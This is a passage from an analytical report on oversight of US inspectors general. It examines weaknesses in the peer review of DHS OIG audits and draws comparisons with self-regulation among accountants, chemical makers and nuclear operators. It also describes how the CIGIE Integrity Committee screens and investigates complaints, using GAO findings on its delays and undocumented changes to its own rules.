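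GAO also missed the problem when it examined the same office's structure, policies and procedures in 2014 and found them consistent with standards. GAO belongs to Congress and has no obvious reason to go easy on inspectors general, which suggests that a lack of independence among the reviewers was not the main difficulty. The written policies may well have been adequate, since the fault lay in how one unit worked. Neither GAO nor the peer reviewers set out to compare the reports with what had happened in the disaster areas, whereas the members of Congress who complained presumably knew something about the Louisiana floods.

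### What happened after the low rating

The 2018 reviewers asked for an off-cycle peer review to confirm that the fixes had worked. DHS OIG agreed and planned it for April 2019, but GAO found that it never took place. In the spring of 2020, the office explained that the fixes were still under way, and its next regular review was due to begin that September. By then it had marked all four 2018 recommendations as closed.

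One of the repairs was a new branch to check audits still in progress. The branch stopped these checks for about nine months in fiscal year 2020 to work on a new manual and other guidance, so some teams published reports without the benefit of its findings.

In March 2021 the office received a clean pass from reviewers who had looked at five reports, one of them by an outside firm. Three months later GAO published a study of the office's management with 21 recommendations, all of which the office accepted. The office had worked without a strategic plan for four of the previous six years and had no quality programme that covered all of its work. Its internal reviewers had reported "systemic and repetitive" weaknesses in how auditors documented their planning and evidence, although they also saw improvement. Three of the five senior audit leaders whom GAO interviewed said the staff were still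 at an early stage in learning to produce good audits consistently.

The passing peer review and GAO's findings do not strictly contradict each other. GAO examined management instead of testing the audits against the Yellow Book, because the peer reviewers were doing that at the time. Its work included matters that an audit peer review largely does not cover, such as late reports. In fiscal year 2017, 8 of the audit division's 102 projects took more than 18 months, and in 2020, 35 of 67 did. An audit of an emergency programme can meet the rules on evidence and still be of little use if it appears after the emergency has ended.

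Some of the office's work also fell outside peer review. GAO counted 191 unclassified reports by the office's own staff from fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Of these, 110 cited the Yellow Book, 44 cited the council's inspection standards, and 37 cited other standards or none. Peer reviewers generally do not look at that last group, which includes urgent alerts and special reviews. About a fifth of these reports therefore had no regular outside check on their quality, and GAO thought special reviews might carry a higher risk than ordinary work. An office could avoid scrutiny by relabeling an awkward audit as a special review, although GAO did not accuse this one of doing so.

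In April 2022, DHS OIG reviewed the office that had passed it in 2015, issuing the *System Report on the Department of Justice's Office of Inspector General Audit* (2022). The council seems to keep two offices from reviewing each other within one cycle, but they can evidently do so over a longer period.

### The odds of drawing a bad audit

Even a diligent and independent team can miss bad audits because it reads so few. Take a hypothetical office that issues 40 audits in a year, of which four are seriously flawed. Reviewers draw five at random. The chance that the first is sound is 36 in 40, the chance that the next is also sound is 35 in 39, and so on. The chance that they miss all four flawed audits is

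(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every flawed audit they read. If they recognise only half, the chance that they find none rises to about 77%.

Finding one flawed audit may not be enough to lower the rating, because under the 2014 guide the team usually needed to see a pattern rather than an isolated problem. In this example, the team has only about a 7% chance of drawing two or more of the four flawed audits.

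Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the audits most likely to have gone wrong. Suppose they pick out ten high-risk audits, perhaps because the auditors were inexperienced or rushed, and those ten include three of the four flawed ones. The reviewers then draw four audits from the high-risk group and one from the other 30. If they have misjudged the risk and all four flawed audits are outside the high-risk group, only one of the five audits they draw could be flawed.

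| How the team chooses five audits | Chance of missing all four | Chance of finding two or more |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57% | 7% |
| Four from a high-risk group that contains three of the flawed audits | 16% | 35% |
| Four from a high-risk group that contains none of them | 87% | 0% |

Selecting audits for review by risk works much better than drawing them at random if the reviewers judge risk well, but worse if they judge it badly. The Homeland Security reports would have been easy to misjudge as low-risk because they came from a routine programme and praised the agency, which had little reason to complain about them. A team looking for bad audits might reasonably have started with the controversial ones.

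Drawing more audits also helps, but the team would have to read 17 of the 40, more than three times as many, to bring the chance of missing all four below 10% with a random draw. The odds can be worse at a larger office. If three of the 147 reports in the 2012 review had been seriously flawed, a random draw of 13 would have missed all three about 76% of the time.

Repeated reviews are more likely to catch a flaw, provided that it lasts and each team draws a new sample. In the original example, there is about a 33% chance that two reviews in a row would both miss the flaw, and about a 19% chance that three would. With a three-year cycle, though, the office could go on publishing bad audits for most of a decade.

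Defenders of peer review can fairly answer that it is meant to assess an office's system and was never promised to find every bad audit. The Postal Service's reviewers warned in 2012 that selected tests would not necessarily detect every weakness. Reviewers can also use the office's internal quality reports and interviews with its staff. At Homeland Security, where staff thought of the flattering reports as "feel good" work, a frank conversation with a junior auditor could have revealed more than another dozen files.

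### Accountants, chemical makers and nuclear operators

Accounting offers the closest comparison. For about 25 years, US accounting firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another in a programme run by the AICPA. The programme was easy to criticise after Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the start of 2002, weeks after the bankruptcy of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited.

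Other evidence is more favourable. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) studied peer review opinions from 1997 to 2003 and found that audit firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. Companies choosing an auditor evidently considered the opinions informative, even though firms could select their own reviewers, which inspectors general cannot do.

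Clients could have been mistaken. Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, tested peer review more directly using the records of an insurer that covered smaller accounting firms against malpractice claims. Firms with more weaknesses reported in their peer reviews were more likely to face negligence claims. So peer reviewers can, on average, tell better firms from worse ones, at least among small firms.

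In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and the accountants' peer reviews then covered only their other work. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman applied a similar test to the new system. They found that peer reviews became less informative once their scope narrowed, and that clients did not react to the board's inspection reports as they had to peer reviews. One likely reason is that the board gives no overall rating. It also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality system private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

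An inspection can make auditors more careful even if its report tells clients little. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept it out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. An outside inspector may therefore be better at improving audits, even if published peer ratings were better at informing clients.

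The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the association set no explicit penalties for poor performance and in the early years required no outside verification. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They found some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Responsible Care relied more on peer pressure than on peers reading one another's files, so the study is better evidence about the effect of having no penalties than about peer review.

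Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of permanent staff and engineers on loan from other companies visit each plant and grade it on a five-point scale. Joseph Rees studied the institute through interviews and documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The public did not see the grades, but the industry's chief executives saw them at a meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. The book's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, which gave each company a reason to care about the worst performers.

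Even there, peer review needed the regulator's help. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees also had no comparison group, because every US nuclear operator belonged to INPO. The regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much INPO improved the industry's safety.

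### How far this carries over to inspectors general

The accountants and nuclear operators seem to differ from the chemical makers in that they faced consequences for a bad result. Accountants lost clients. Nuclear executives lost standing among their peers, and INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. An inspector general with a low rating keeps auditing the same agency, which cannot hire a different auditor. At Homeland Security, the low rating in 2018 did not lead to the extra review that the reviewers had requested.

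Inspectors general also have less reason to fear one another's mistakes, because a bad audit at one office may embarrass the others but does not threaten to close them. And they lack an independent measure of results. Researchers can compare the ratings of reactors, factories and accountants with unexpected shutdowns, reported emissions and negligence lawsuits. For inspectors general, almost the only comparable event is a retraction.

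In other respects, inspectors general start from a better position. Outsiders write the audit standards, the council assigns the reviewers, the law makes participation compulsory, and the public can see the ratings. GAO can also examine an office at Congress's request, but does not do so routinely. The ratings probably help show which offices are weaker, as the accountants' ratings did, but a pass is poor evidence that any particular audit is right.

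The main reasons to keep peers as reviewers are expertise and cost. Auditors from another inspector general's office already know the Yellow Book and how federal agencies respond to an audit. A separate inspectorate would have to hire people like them, probably from the same offices, and Congress would have to pay for it. Reviewers also bring ideas back to their own offices. In a CIGIE survey from around 2011, several offices said they valued seeing how others of similar size worked, and one wanted every team to report good practices for the council to share.

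Some comments in the same survey were more critical. One respondent wrote that offices often saw assigning staff to peer reviews as a "necessary nuisance". Another complained that reviewers sometimes treated any departure from their own office's methods as a breach of the standards. Someone also asked for clearer guidance on how many audits to sample.

One respondent suggested having a single team, drawn from several offices, carry out all or most of a year's reviews. Its members would be able to compare many offices and would get more practice at guessing which audits are bad. Based on the calculation above, better guesses would probably help more than reading a few extra files. Several other respondents expected mixed teams to be slower, costlier and harder to manage.

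## Receiving and screening complaints against inspectors general

Anyone with internet access can report an inspector general's misconduct to the Integrity Committee. One member of the committee's staff then decides which complaints the committee will consider.

### Who sits on the committee

By law the committee has six members. The council's chair appoints four inspectors general, who must include both establishment IGs and designated federal entity IGs. The other two members, who come from outside the profession, are the FBI official who sits on the council and the director of the Office of Government Ethics, who may send someone else. According to the U.S. Code, the committee elects one of its four inspectors general as chair for a two-year term. The head of the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials, advises the committee on the law or names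 a deputy to do so.

CIGIE's *Integrity Committee* lists T. March Bell, the inspector general for Health and Human Services, as chair. The other inspectors general on the committee are William Kirk of the Small Business Administration, John Walk of the Department of Agriculture and Stephen Ravas of the Farm Credit Administration, the only designated federal entity among the four. Maura Leary represents the Office of Government Ethics, and Thomas Seiler represents the FBI.

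Inspectors general hold four of the committee's six seats as well as the chair, which the FBI held under President Clinton's 1996 order. The two outside members cannot outvote them but see every case that reaches the committee, which makes it harder for the inspectors general to quietly drop a complaint against a colleague.

All six members have full-time jobs elsewhere. The daily work falls to a program manager and two attorneys, with a third attorney on loan.

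### Covered persons and wrongdoing

The committee may examine inspectors general, the staff who report directly to them, and the holders of any other posts that inspectors general designate in a yearly list to the committee. It may also examine the Special Counsel and the principal deputy, because their office, which protects whistleblowers across the government, is poorly placed to investigate its own head. CIGIE's *Guidance and FAQs* also counts as covered persons anyone filling these posts temporarily and former holders whose alleged misconduct took place while they were in the post.

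An inspector general who receives an allegation against a senior aide must refer it to the committee only if two conditions are met: no other executive agency with jurisdiction can take the matter, and the inspector general decides that an internal investigation would not be objective or might not look objective. That decision is awkward when the accused is the inspector general's own deputy. The person complaining can avoid this problem by going straight to the committee.

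The committee's own rules define "allegations of wrongdoing," a term the statute uses without defining. CIGIE's *Integrity Committee Process and Policies* lists procedures from January 2018, with addenda from March 2021 and March 2026. Under the committee's definition, wrongdoing includes abuse of authority while carrying out official duties or acting under color of office, substantial misconduct such as gross mismanagement or gross waste of money, and substantial violations of a law, rule, or regulation.

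CIGIE gives two invented examples. In one, an acting deputy inspector general removes criticism of the agency head from an audit report because she wants the agency head to choose her as the permanent inspector general. In the other, an inspector general orders more than $20,000 of supplies and takes them home for his spouse's business. The second could happen in any government office, but the first involves an inspector general's central duty, and an outsider could not detect it by reading the published audit. Words like "gross" and "substantial" presumably exclude minor matters such as one careless expense claim.

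### From the web form to the meeting

The committee prefers complaints through a form on its website, but also accepts email, post and fax. It tells people not to contact its members directly. Complainants may remain anonymous, but then the staff may be unable to ask them for missing details or tell them the result. The committee will not disclose a name without consent unless its chair decides that disclosure is unavoidable or the law requires it. In an office of ten people, the details of a complaint can easily reveal who wrote it even if the committee withholds the name.

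The program manager reads each complaint and decides whether it is relevant to a covered person. If it is, the program manager gives it a case number and sends it to the Allegation Review Group, according to GAO. The group consists of the committee's lawyer and one representative each from the Office of Special Counsel and the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section. The Office of Special Counsel looks for prohibited personnel practices, such as retaliation or discrimination in hiring, and investigates those itself. The Justice Department takes complaints about possible crimes. If a complaint is about the Special Counsel, that office's representative must step aside.

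The law allows seven days for this sorting. Even if one of the two agencies takes the complaint, the program manager puts it on the agenda for the committee's next meeting. The committee may investigate related allegations at the same time.

The committee meets about every three weeks. Before each meeting, the program manager writes a summary of each case, which names the subject and the complainant, outlines the allegations and notes which members have recused themselves. The committee's lawyer is supposed to provide a written legal analysis at least seven days ahead.

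At the meeting, members can close the case, ask the complainant or someone else for more information, ask the subject to respond, or refer the case to the committee's chair for investigation. According to CIGIE's *Generic Process for Incoming Allegations*, they may refer a case for investigation without first asking the subject to respond.

A subject who does get a request has 20 days to reply and may hire a private lawyer but may not be represented by a government lawyer. CIGIE advises answering each allegation in detail, with documents, because a general denial is ordinarily not enough. The subject can try to end the matter at this stage by showing that no reasonable person who had read both the complaint and the reply would expect further inquiry to prove misconduct. The subject should also promise not to look for the source of the complaint or retaliate if the source becomes known.

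The committee has 30 days from the Allegation Review Group's referral to decide whether to investigate. It can take another 30 if it sends Congress a written explanation specific to the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* (2023) puts the whole process at up to 217 days without extensions: seven for sorting the complaint, 30 for the decision, 150 for the investigation and 30 for forwarding the report.

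The 30 days allowed for the decision look too short if the committee wants to hear from the subject. Suppose it meets every 21 days. The legal analysis is due a week before the first meeting, so that meeting can hardly take place before day 7. If members then ask for a response, they will not discuss it until the next meeting, three weeks later. They can decide at that meeting by day 30 only if the first one falls on day 7, 8 or 9. Otherwise they must ask for an extension or decide between meetings.

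The committee tells a complainant when it refers the complaint to another agency or reaches a final decision, but gives no other updates on its progress. A 2022 amendment requires more for complaints from members of Congress. If the committee closes one without an investigation, its chair must explain to the leaders of two congressional committees within 60 days how it evaluated the allegation.

### Sixteen thousand complaints and fifteen investigations

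According to GAO, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations between October 2020 and March 2025. About 2.8% of the complaints became cases. The committee completed about one investigation for every 31 cases it opened and every 1,083 complaints it received.

The last two figures do not measure how likely a case or complaint was to lead to an investigation, because GAO did not trace the 15 investigations back to the 460 cases. Each of the five investigations GAO examined closely had taken more than a year, so some of the 15 probably began before October 2020, and the committee may still have been investigating some of the 460 cases in March 2025.

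The committee had sent none of the 79 cases in GAO's random sample for investigation. If it had sent 15 of the 458 cases from which GAO drew the sample, or 3.3%, a random sample of 79 would have missed all 15 only about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence, but the true rate for cases opened in those years may well be lower than 3.3%.

A low rate of investigation could mean that inspectors general protect one another, but it could equally mean that most complaints had no merit or were sent to the wrong place. Anyone can fill in the form, and many who do may be angry with an agency or an ordinary employee, which the committee can't investigate. The same person may also file many complaints. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, because a committee could investigate many trivial complaints and still ignore the serious ones.

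Reading a sample of the rejected complaints would show how many deserved a hearing. GAO's sample cannot show this because it included only complaints that the program manager had accepted. GAO's estimate that about 97% of complainants received an immediate acknowledgement, one of its more favorable findings, likewise covers only people whose complaints became cases.

### The "Frivolous" folder

When the program manager considers a complaint too irrelevant and unsupported to be worth the committee's time, it stays in the manager's mailbox, in a subfolder labelled "Frivolous". The committee's written standards require its legal counsel to review these complaints and agree that they are frivolous, but GAO found that counsel did not do so. Counsel explained that in January 2021 the committee's chair had left the decision to the program manager alone. Nobody recorded the change or amended the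 standards. Counsel also said that meeting agendas include some information about frivolous correspondence, so members can ask for more.

That is a poor substitute for having a second person read the complaint. A busy inspector general is unlikely to ask about a complaint that a colleague has already labelled frivolous, and if the label is wrong, a line on an agenda may not show why.

The volume makes mistakes likely. The committee received about 300 complaints a month, or roughly 14 every working day. GAO does not say how many complaints were in the folder, but 15,785 did not become cases. If the program manager had been wrong about 1% of those, the committee would have missed about 158 complaints that it should have considered, a third as many as it saw.

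Some valid complaints are also easy to mistake for baseless ones. A frightened employee may leave out names and dates, and someone who has suffered retaliation may write an angry, disorganised account. CIGIE warns that vague statements are generally not enough to justify an investigation, but a second reader might find in a rambling message one specific allegation that staff could check.

The program manager's independence is also a concern, because the program manager handles complaints about inspectors general while working for a council that inspectors general run. GAO reported no sign that anyone had pressed the program manager to suppress a complaint, but if someone did, no one else would routinely review that complaint. A required second review would also protect an honest program manager from suspicion of suppressing complaints.

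Two other offices that investigate senior officials have more than one person review a complaint. At the Defense Department's inspector general, investigators and managers review complaints before the office's leaders decide what to do with them. At the Agriculture Department's inspector general, hotline analysts and then managers review complaints before anyone opens a case.

GAO recommended that counsel review the complaints that the program manager considers frivolous and document the conclusion. That could mean reading as many as 3,500 complaints a year, which is a lot for such a small legal staff, though most should take little time. Checking a random sample would take less time. If counsel read 300 rejected complaints and agreed with every rejection, the committee could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the program manager's rejections were wrong. But a sample would miss most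 of the wrongly rejected complaints, so it would work best as a fallback if counsel cannot review them all.

### Missed deadlines

To see how the committee handled the complaints it accepted, GAO set aside two of the 460 cases, at least one because it involved classified material. It drew a random sample of 80 from the remaining 458 and dropped one that was outside the study's scope. GAO excluded any matter involving its own inspector general. Its estimates have a margin of error of at most ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

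An estimated 24% of cases met every applicable time limit, though the true share could be as low as 14% or as high as 34%. GAO reports each type of delay as a share of the 76% of cases that missed at least one limit, and the last column below converts these figures into rough shares of all cases. Some cases missed more than one limit.

| What went wrong | Share of late cases | Rough share of all cases |
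|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel took more than seven business days to decide whether to forward the complaint | 49% | 37% |
| Counsel did not write a legal analysis at least seven days before the meeting | 46% | 35% |
| Staff sent the closing letter more than seven days after the decision | 14% | 11% |
| The complaint was not on the agenda of the next meeting after the group's decision | 11% | 8% |

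The most common delay came from the two outside agencies. Their representatives take part in screening partly so that inspectors general do not decide alone where to send a complaint against a colleague, and this safeguard evidently slows the process.

The missing legal analyses are harder to judge, because some were omitted deliberately. Counsel told GAO that in 2019 the committee's chair had decided a spoken briefing was enough in several cases. In 2022 the chair allowed spoken briefings whenever the attorney on a case thought them more efficient. This seems sensible for a complaint that is plainly outside the committee's powers. But in a difficult case, members would first hear the legal arguments at the meeting where they had to vote, and would have little chance to spot a weak one.

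Counsel described some of the other delays as inadvertent. Others depended on when a complaint arrived, how much material came with it, and whether the staff needed to ask for more.

### Who has stepped aside

Documentation was better than timeliness. GAO estimates that about 92% of cases met all the documentation requirements. The most common gap was a missing note of a member's recusal, in about 4% of cases (range 1% to 10%), or about three of the 79 files sampled.

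Recusal matters a great deal when inspectors general screen complaints about one another, because there are about 70 of them and a committee member may have worked for the subject of a complaint or may lead the office it concerns. The committee's standards put recusals in the case summary because members read it before they meet. Otherwise, a member might discuss the allegation with a colleague who has recused themselves because of a friendship with the accused.

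Counsel replied that the committee has recorded recusals in the minutes since March 2024, as its published procedures require. Minutes are written too late to prevent a conversation before the meeting. But the committee's new case management system lets staff block recused members from opening the file, which is probably a better safeguard than a note if the staff know about the conflict in time. GAO found that records were missing, but did not report that anyone with a conflict had voted.

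The committee departed from its written standards on recusal records, legal briefings and the frivolous folder, each time without amending the standards or recording the decision in a memo. Its chair serves for only two years, so a new chair could inherit these unwritten exceptions without knowing who made them or why. A complainant or an accused inspector general would be even less likely to know which rules applied.

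### The response to GAO

The council agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. In the three that concern intake and screening, GAO asked for the second review of frivolous complaints, ways to meet the time limits, and complete case summaries that include recusals. The council promised to improve timeliness and documentation and to keep its internal standards up to date.

The committee's chair, Cheryl Mason, also blamed its design. In a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?*, she pointed to the committee's rotating membership, its members' full-time jobs elsewhere and its reliance on other offices to investigate. These features could explain some of the delays and perhaps the habit of changing rules informally. They do not explain why the folder went unreviewed, because the written standards assigned that review to the committee's own legal staff.

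On July 1, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Mason asking for a list of corrective actions and a detailed plan by July 15. It said it was considering all options, including taking the duty to investigate away from the council. In late July, GAO still listed all eight recommendations as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed that the council had carried out any of them.

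## Investigating a fellow inspector general and deciding the case

The Integrity Committee employs no investigators. When it votes to investigate an inspector general, its chair has to find another inspector general's office to do the work. This assisting office collects the evidence and writes a report, and the committee then decides whether the accused did wrong.

### Finding an assisting office

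The U.S. Code requires the committee to rotate these investigations among inspectors general and to avoid conflicts of interest. As far as possible, the committee must also choose an office similar in size to the accused's, though this rule does not apply to offices with fewer than 50 auditors and investigators.

In December 2022 Congress added a rule that an establishment office should investigate any case at another establishment office. Congress presumably did not want an inspector general appointed by the head of a small agency to investigate one appointed by the president. GAO describes the rule as a strict requirement, but in the statute it follows the words "to the extent possible", which seems to give the committee some discretion.

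The rule leaves few offices to choose from. Of the 33 establishment IGs, one leads the office under investigation, and three more sit on the committee and would have to judge their own staff's work if their offices investigated. Of the remaining 29 offices, probably only a handful are comparable in size to an office with 700 employees, like the one at Homeland Security.

Committee officials told GAO that they had trouble finding offices that would lend staff and treat the case as a high priority. Offices have reason to be reluctant. The council reimburses them, but they cannot quickly replace experienced investigators, and their inspectors general may have to work alongside the accused for years afterwards. The committee seems to rely on volunteers, although on paper the chair could insist. The U.S. Code says that agencies and entities on the council "shall provide assistance necessary" when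 the chair asks.

The search for an office also uses up investigation time, because the law gives the chair 150 days from the committee's referral to complete an investigation. If finding an office and agreeing on terms takes 45 days, the investigators have 105 left.

### The agreement

The assisting office signs a memorandum of understanding with the council. The memorandum incorporates a letter from the committee's chair that describes the allegations and sets the scope of the investigation. According to GAO, the memorandum gives the chair full control of the investigation, commits the office to the council's investigation standards, and requires a progress report every 30 days. The council reimburses the office for staff hours and costs such as travel and transcripts.

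CIGIE says that an assisting office keeps all the powers of an inspector general while it works for the committee. It can demand documents from the accused's office, interview the staff there and issue subpoenas. This settles a problem that Ralph Tarr raised at the Justice Department in 1982, when it seemed that investigators on loan might lose their subpoena power.

Investigators who come across other misconduct must tell the chair promptly. If it looks criminal, the committee consults the Justice Department. Otherwise the chair can widen the investigation.

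### Being investigated

An inspector general under investigation still runs the office that holds the evidence and employs most of the witnesses. CIGIE therefore advises the accused to stay out of the office's decisions about which documents to hand over and which staff to make available. It also warns that asking witnesses for help with a defence may look like interference and lead to further allegations. This advice protects frightened employees, but it also leaves an innocent inspector general to reconstruct events without the colleagues who remember them.

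In April 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general, two of his senior staff and a retired official sued the council. Their *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2023) gives a hostile account of what the process is like for the people in it. Kristen Fredricks, the inspector general's chief of staff, was a witness when the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated how her office had hired a law firm. By her account the interview lasted five and a half hours. The committee's rules kept her office's lawyers from helping her, so she paid a private lawyer more than $4,000, although she knew about the contract only because of her job. A week later the committee told her that she was the subject of a different complaint. An earlier complaint had ended without any finding against her, but she had no way to recover what it had cost her.

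The plaintiffs also argue that the committee presumes guilt when it asks the accused to refute a complaint. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the committee uses the reply to decide whether to investigate at all and needs proof before it can find against anyone. Their objection about legal fees is stronger, because even witnesses and people whom the committee clears have to pay their own. The committee completes only three or four investigations a year, so reimbursing them for reasonable costs would probably add little to its budget.

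### From the draft report to the decision

When the assisting office has a draft report, its deputy inspector general or another senior official must personally check it against the investigation standards. The accused may then read the draft and the exhibits, with other people's private details blacked out. To read the exhibits, the accused normally has to visit CIGIE's office in Washington, or FBI headquarters if the case involves classified material. The accused has only ten days to comment on an investigation that may have taken more than a year. CIGIE passes the comments to the investigators, who can change the report, and the committee also considers the comments.

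The members first ask whether a preponderance of the evidence supports the facts in the report, meaning the facts are more likely true than not. If so, they ask whether those facts give them a reasonable basis to conclude that the person committed wrongdoing.

Suppose an inspector general gave a large contract to a former colleague without competition. Emails and invoices may prove this beyond doubt, but the members must still decide whether it was gross mismanagement or just a poor decision, and the documents may not help much with that. The wording leaves them wide discretion, because a conclusion can have a reasonable basis even if other reasonable people would reject it.

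If the evidence has gaps, the committee can ask for more work. Otherwise it writes its own final report, attaches the assisting office's report as an appendix, and sends both to the appointing authority. CIGIE's *Reports of Investigation* lists 16 published reports, the latest numbered 22-063. If the first two digits stand for the year, the committee opened all of the listed cases in 2022 or earlier.

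### Five investigations

GAO examined the files of five of the committee's 15 completed investigations. It hand-picked the five to cover several kinds of office and to include cases with and without substantiated allegations. Two reviewers read each file separately and then settled their differences. Because the sample was hand-picked, it cannot show how common a problem was among all 15.

| What the rules require | What GAO found in the five files |
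|---|---|
| The chair completes the investigation within 150 days | None met the limit; they took from 427 to 1,246 days, about 2.8 to 8.3 times as long |
| The assisting office reports its progress to the committee every 30 days | 37 of 90 reports missing, with gaps in every case |
| After day 150, the chair briefs Congress every 30 days | 10 of 73 updates missing |
| The investigators are independent and plan their work properly | No record that the committee checked either |
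| Bills include supporting information | Detail varied and was often thin; the committee paid every bill |

Politicians and reporters have overstated these results. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026) describes investigations as "routinely" missing the deadline, and Lucas (2026), in *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, gave 427 days as the minimum length of an investigation. That was the shortest investigation among five files, and one of the other ten cases could have been shorter.

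Even so, most of the 15 investigations probably finished late. If eight had finished on time, a random sample of five would have been all late less than 1% of the time. GAO did not choose its sample at random, but it reports choosing for variety in offices and outcomes, not for delay.

The case that lasted 1,246 days, almost three and a half years, may have been unusual. If an update to Congress was due every 30 days after day 150, that case accounted for about 36 of the 73 updates. The other four cases would then have averaged about nine updates each, which suggests that they lasted around 14 months on average.

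Committee officials blamed the delays on difficulty finding offices that were willing to help and had the time. The council added, in a reply printed with GAO's findings, that its staff have no authority over the borrowed investigators. Turnover on the committee probably added to the delays, since the longest investigation must have outlasted at least one chair's two-year term.

The committee's lawyer said that most of the missing updates to Congress were omitted inadvertently. The missing progress reports from the assisting offices matter more, because a chair who has heard nothing from the investigators for months has little to tell Congress and may not notice that a case has stalled.

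### Who checks the investigators

An investigator might once have worked for the accused, or might hope to. The council's standards require investigators to be independent, but none of the five files recorded that anyone at the committee had checked their independence or read their plans. Committee officials told GAO that they do not control whom an assisting office assigns, have to trust it to follow the standards, and could not force it to send its monthly reports. The memorandum gives the chair full control of the investigation, so either the officials underestimated their powers or the clause gives the chair little actual control.

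The committee had been relying on peer review to catch bad work. It expected assisting offices to include its cases among the investigations their own peer reviewers could pick. If the reviewers picked one, the assisting office was supposed to notify the committee. The committee's lawyer told GAO that the committee had never received such a notice. The committee also had no process for reading the results of those peer reviews or for making sure that its cases were available for selection.

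The committee's reasoning was circular. It accepted the quality of an investigation without checking because a peer reviewer might check it, but reviewers had no duty to do so. CIGIE leaves that choice to the two offices involved, so the office that did the investigation helps decide whether anyone reviews it.

Even if everyone acted in good faith, the safeguard would be weak because reviewers could easily miss the case by chance. If an assisting office had closed 100 investigations and reviewers read ten at random, they would have a 10% chance of reading the one it did for the committee. They would also usually read it long after the appointing authority had acted on it. Their review might improve the next investigation, but it could do little for someone already wronged by a careless one.

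In its reply, the council pointed out that a senior official of the assisting office must approve the draft report. This is useful, but it means the office is checking its own work. The council also said the committee was discussing how to improve its oversight and would revise the memorandum. Two easy additions would be a signed statement of independence from each investigator and a plan that the committee's lawyers approve before the interviews start.

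### When the committee disagrees with its investigators

In four of the five files, the committee's conclusions differed from those of the assisting office.

In one case the investigators concluded that an official had lacked candour in answering their questions, and counted this as inappropriate conduct. The committee attributed the poor answers to the four years that had passed since the events, and found the allegation unsubstantiated. The delay may have affected the verdict, since an official who gives a wrong answer about something four years ago may be lying or may have forgotten. The investigators' report and the committee's report also relied on different interpretations of the law, which the committee's report did not discuss.

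In another case, the investigators thought the evidence showed that the accused had more likely than not abused their authority and behaved inappropriately. The committee found neither allegation substantiated and gave no reason.

In a third disagreement, the committee made the accused look worse than the investigators had. The investigators had divided one allegation into several parts and found only one of them true, so they called the allegation partly substantiated. The committee presented the proven part as if it were the whole allegation and reported it as fully substantiated. Its lawyer told GAO that the committee does not use partial findings, but the final report did not include this explanation.

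In the remaining case, the investigators substantiated one allegation and rejected three. The committee agreed with the substantiated finding but did not mention the other three allegations because, according to its lawyer, it had never assigned them. The file did not show whether the chair had known that the investigators were looking into them. The three allegations appeared in a published appendix without a decision clearing the accused.

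GAO objected that an agency head or a President who reads both reports may not know which to act on. The committee's lawyer replied that the final reports adequately addressed the assisting offices' findings and were clear, final determinations.

The committee is right that the decision belongs to it. Congress asked it to assess each report, which would have little point if it had to accept the investigators' conclusions. Disagreement may even be a good sign, because it suggests that the members read the evidence. GAO did not judge the merits of the four cases, so the committee may have been right in all of them.

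The committee should still explain its decisions even though it has the final word, and a paragraph would often be enough. Appeal courts have authority over lower courts too, and they normally give reasons when they reverse a decision. The need is greater here because both of the outright reversals favoured the accused. Two cases from a hand-picked sample do not show that inspectors general protect their colleagues, but they could lead readers to suspect it. When a committee with an inspector general majority clears a colleague whom its own investigators had found at fault, and gives no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or did the colleague a favour.

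By April 2026 the council had accepted that conflicting conclusions could cause confusion. It promised to rule on every allegation, distinguish full from partial findings, and explain any difference. It also said, in the letter that GAO printed, that the committee now asks assisting offices for "fact-only" reports, which give no opinion on whether the accused did wrong.

There is a reasonable case for this change, since investigators are good at establishing what happened, while the committee sees every case and can apply terms such as "abuse of authority" more consistently. But the committee will rarely have a disagreement with its investigators to explain. Under the old practice, a reader could compare the two reports and see that the committee had been more lenient than its investigators. With fact-only reports, the reader would have to work that out from the evidence.

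The new practice may also make it harder for the accused to defend themselves. Until now, they could see in the draft report which conclusions they needed to rebut. If the draft contains only facts, they may not learn how the committee interprets those facts until it has decided the case. The committee could avoid this by sending them its proposed conclusions for comment. When GAO finished its work, the committee had not updated its policies, which still required assisting offices to include conclusions.

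### What the investigations cost

GAO reports the committee's planned spending for five fiscal years. The $1.3 million that the council set aside for 2025 covers only investigations, and the committee's own staff cost extra.

| Fiscal year | Investigations | Committee staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.80 million | $0.38 million | $1.18 million |
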